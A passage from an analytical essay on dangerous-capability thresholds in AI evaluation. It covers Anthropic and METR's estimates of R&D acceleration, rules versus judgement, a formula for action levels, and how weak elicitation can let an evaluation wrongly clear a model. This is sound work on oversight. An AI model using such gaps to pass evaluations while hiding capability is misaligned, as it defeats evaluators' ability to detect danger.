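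In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

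METR published two assessments on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The second assessment covered the pace of progress up to October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read it and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

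In a document released on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this on what it had observed from current models.

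Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But a doubling is a prediction model only if someone also specifies how to measure it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The examples below apply some possible rules to that result. None of the rules comes from Anthropic's policy.

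| Possible rule | Relevant figure | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The whole confidence interval lies above 2 | Starts at 1.5 | No |
| The confidence interval includes 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes |
| At least one reasonable analysis gives 2 | Up to 2.9 | Yes |
| The best estimate is at least 2 when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 | No |
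| Only AI's share of the acceleration counts | About 1.7 | No |

The last row uses METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). A toxicologist would call a result this close to a cut-off borderline and ask for more evidence.

Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Its filing describes much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators". A benchmark shows that progress has sped up only after the research behind the improvement is finished, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. It isn't clear which conclusion would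 have suited Anthropic, since a company selling shares has reasons both to disclose a risk and to advertise rapid progress.

### Should people or rules decide?

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a fixed rule. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors continued. Competition is a reason to avoid commitments that would put the company at a disadvantage, but it has no bearing on whether rules or people are better at recognising a dangerous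 model.

The most important argument for judgement is that nobody knows the right cut-off, since evaluators have hardly any models with known dangerous abilities to check it against. A precise rule with an arbitrary cut-off could give false confidence.

The evidence also comes in forms that are hard to combine. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and looked at data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. There is no formula for converting an alarming interview into a score. A fixed rule also depends on tests that can stop being informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A rule tied to those tests would have become useless,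 while people could turn to other evidence.

The case for rules is that judgement leaves too much room for convenient readings. The public and private versions of the August report drew on the same estimate, but "less than 2" and "just under 2, and plausibly more" give readers different impressions. A rule requiring Anthropic to publish the estimate and its uncertainty would have removed the difference. Judgement can also rest on weak evidence. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report cited a staff survey that METR thought was of little use for judging the level of risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

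Under Guideline 497, a rule decides the clear cases, and people weigh other evidence only when the rule gives no answer, which happened for one chemical in five. An AI developer could do the same with a cyber evaluation. A clearly high score would trigger safeguards automatically, and a clearly low one would clear the model for a fixed period. For scores in between, a panel would decide and publish its reasons. The developer would still have to choose provisional cut-offs without good evidence, but it would have to do so before knowing which of its models they would affect.

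Hacking may be the best capability to try this on, because evaluators have more tests for it than for most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's risk reports concentrate on other risks, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models, apparently because Anthropic doesn't consider them catastrophic enough on their own.

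### Acting before the danger level

A toxicologist can apply a cut-off directly, because a chemical will be no more potent next month than it is today. An AI evaluator has to allow for models that improve before the next test. The score at which to act, or *action level*, therefore has to be lower than the score at which a model becomes dangerous:

action level = danger level − growth per month × months until the next test − 1.645 × standard error

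Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 50 percent of a set of realistic hacking tasks. Scores rise by 4 percentage points a month, evaluators test every three months, and a score has a standard error of 3 points. Then:

50 − 4 × 3 − 1.645 × 3 = 33.1

The growth term subtracts 12 points because a model whose true level is 38 percent today will have a successor or improved version that solves 50 percent by the next test. The error term subtracts another 5 because a model with a true level of 38 percent may score lower by chance. With the factor of 1.645, a model at exactly 38 percent has a 95 percent chance of scoring above the action level.

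All the inputs are assumptions, and they don't matter equally.

| Change to the example | Action level |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Danger level is 40% instead of 50% | 23% |
| Scores grow by 8 points a month instead of 4 | 21% |
| Scores grow by 2 points a month | 39% |
| Tests are monthly instead of every three months | 41% |
| Tests are every six months | 21% |
| Standard error is 5 points instead of 3 | 30% |
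| Standard error is 1.5 points | 36% |
| Safeguards take a month to put in place | 29% |

Each one-point change in the danger level changes the action level by one point, and the danger level is the input with the least evidence behind it. Evaluators can estimate the standard error by repeating the test, and they can choose how often to test. Testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the action level by eight points, which means fewer false alarms. Halving the standard error raises it by only about two and a half points.

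Growth is the input most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. If evaluators estimate it from past models and progress then doubles, as METR thinks it roughly did at Anthropic, the correct action level falls from 33 to 21 percent. A model that scores 30 percent would pass under the old figure and reach 54 percent before the next test. Evaluators could guard against this by treating growth as uncertain. If monthly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and growth that is fast one month tends to stay fast for the quarter, the standard deviation over three months is 4.5 points. Combined with the error in the score, this lowers the action level to about 29 percent.

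The formula also assumes steady growth, which is reasonable near the middle of the scale but not near the ends. With a danger level of 10 percent, it gives an action level below zero. Scores usually rise slowly at first, so growth of four points a month is unlikely at that level. The impossible answer is still a useful sign that the tasks are too hard for the purpose. Evaluators who worry about a model that succeeds one time in ten need easier tasks, which would show progress earlier. Models also improve unevenly. A developer may release nothing for a quarter and then gain 20 points at once, so it should also test each major new model before release, even if no test is scheduled.

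### What a low score rules out

A confirmed success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows inability only if the evaluator tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. In the example, suppose that the evaluator's prompts and tools bring out only three quarters of what a skilled attacker would get from the model. A model that could solve 38 percent of the tasks would then score 28.5 percent, and the evaluator would have to lower the action level to about 24 percent to catch it. An evaluator who kept the level at 33 percent would wrongly clear the model with great confidence.

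In the h-CLAT, a laboratory may report a negative result only if the highest concentration it tested reduced the cells' survival by at least 10 percent or was the highest the protocol allows for that chemical. Damage to the cells is evidence that enough of the chemical reached them to have had an effect.

An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule. A low score would count as a negative only if performance had stopped rising as the evaluator added computing budget and tried new prompts, or if the evaluator had spent as much as a realistic attacker could. Otherwise, the result would be inconclusive, however low the score. AISI found no plateau on its cyber ranges, so evaluators of long attacks would often have to match the attacker's spending, which could be very expensive if the attacker were as rich as a government.

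Neither condition is proof, so a rule of this kind should set an expiry date for a negative result, and evaluators should retest an old model when someone publishes a better scaffold.

### Which mistake costs more?

Any cut-off trades missed dangers against false alarms. The usual rule in decision theory is to act when the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of acting. If a missed danger costs M and an unnecessary safeguard costs F, that happens when the probability of danger is greater than:

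F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5 percent. The action-level calculation uses the same 5 percent, so its factor of 1.645 already contains a judgement about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The next table changes only that ratio from the example. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that, before the test, the evaluator had no reason to expect one score more than another.

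| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability of danger exceeds | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 38% |
| 4 times as high | 20% | 35% |
| 19 times as high | 5% | 33% |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 31% |
| 999 times as high | 0.1% | 29% |

Even enormous differences in cost move the action level by only about nine points, less than a doubling of growth does. People who disagree strongly about the costs could therefore still roughly agree on a cut-off if the test is precise. With a standard error of ten points, as in a test of 24 tasks, the action level would range from 38 down to 7 percent, and the disagreement would matter a great deal.

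The OECD's experts faced the same question when they considered borderline results. One option was to treat borderline positives as positive and only borderline negatives as uncertain, which would suit a regulator who most wants to avoid missing sensitisers. Most of the experts preferred to treat both as uncertain because they thought the first option depended more on regulators' needs than on science. Someone also gave medicines as a case where false positives are undesirable. The experts made treating both as uncertain the default but left the more cautious option open to regulators.

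Toxicologists measure how uncertain a result is, and regulators decide which kind of error to prefer. AI developers often do both jobs for their own models. The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, such as a delayed release, but other people bear much of the harm from a missed danger. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore set its cut-off too high. A regulator could correct this without running any evaluations. It would set how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and the developer would calculate the action level from published figures for growth and error.
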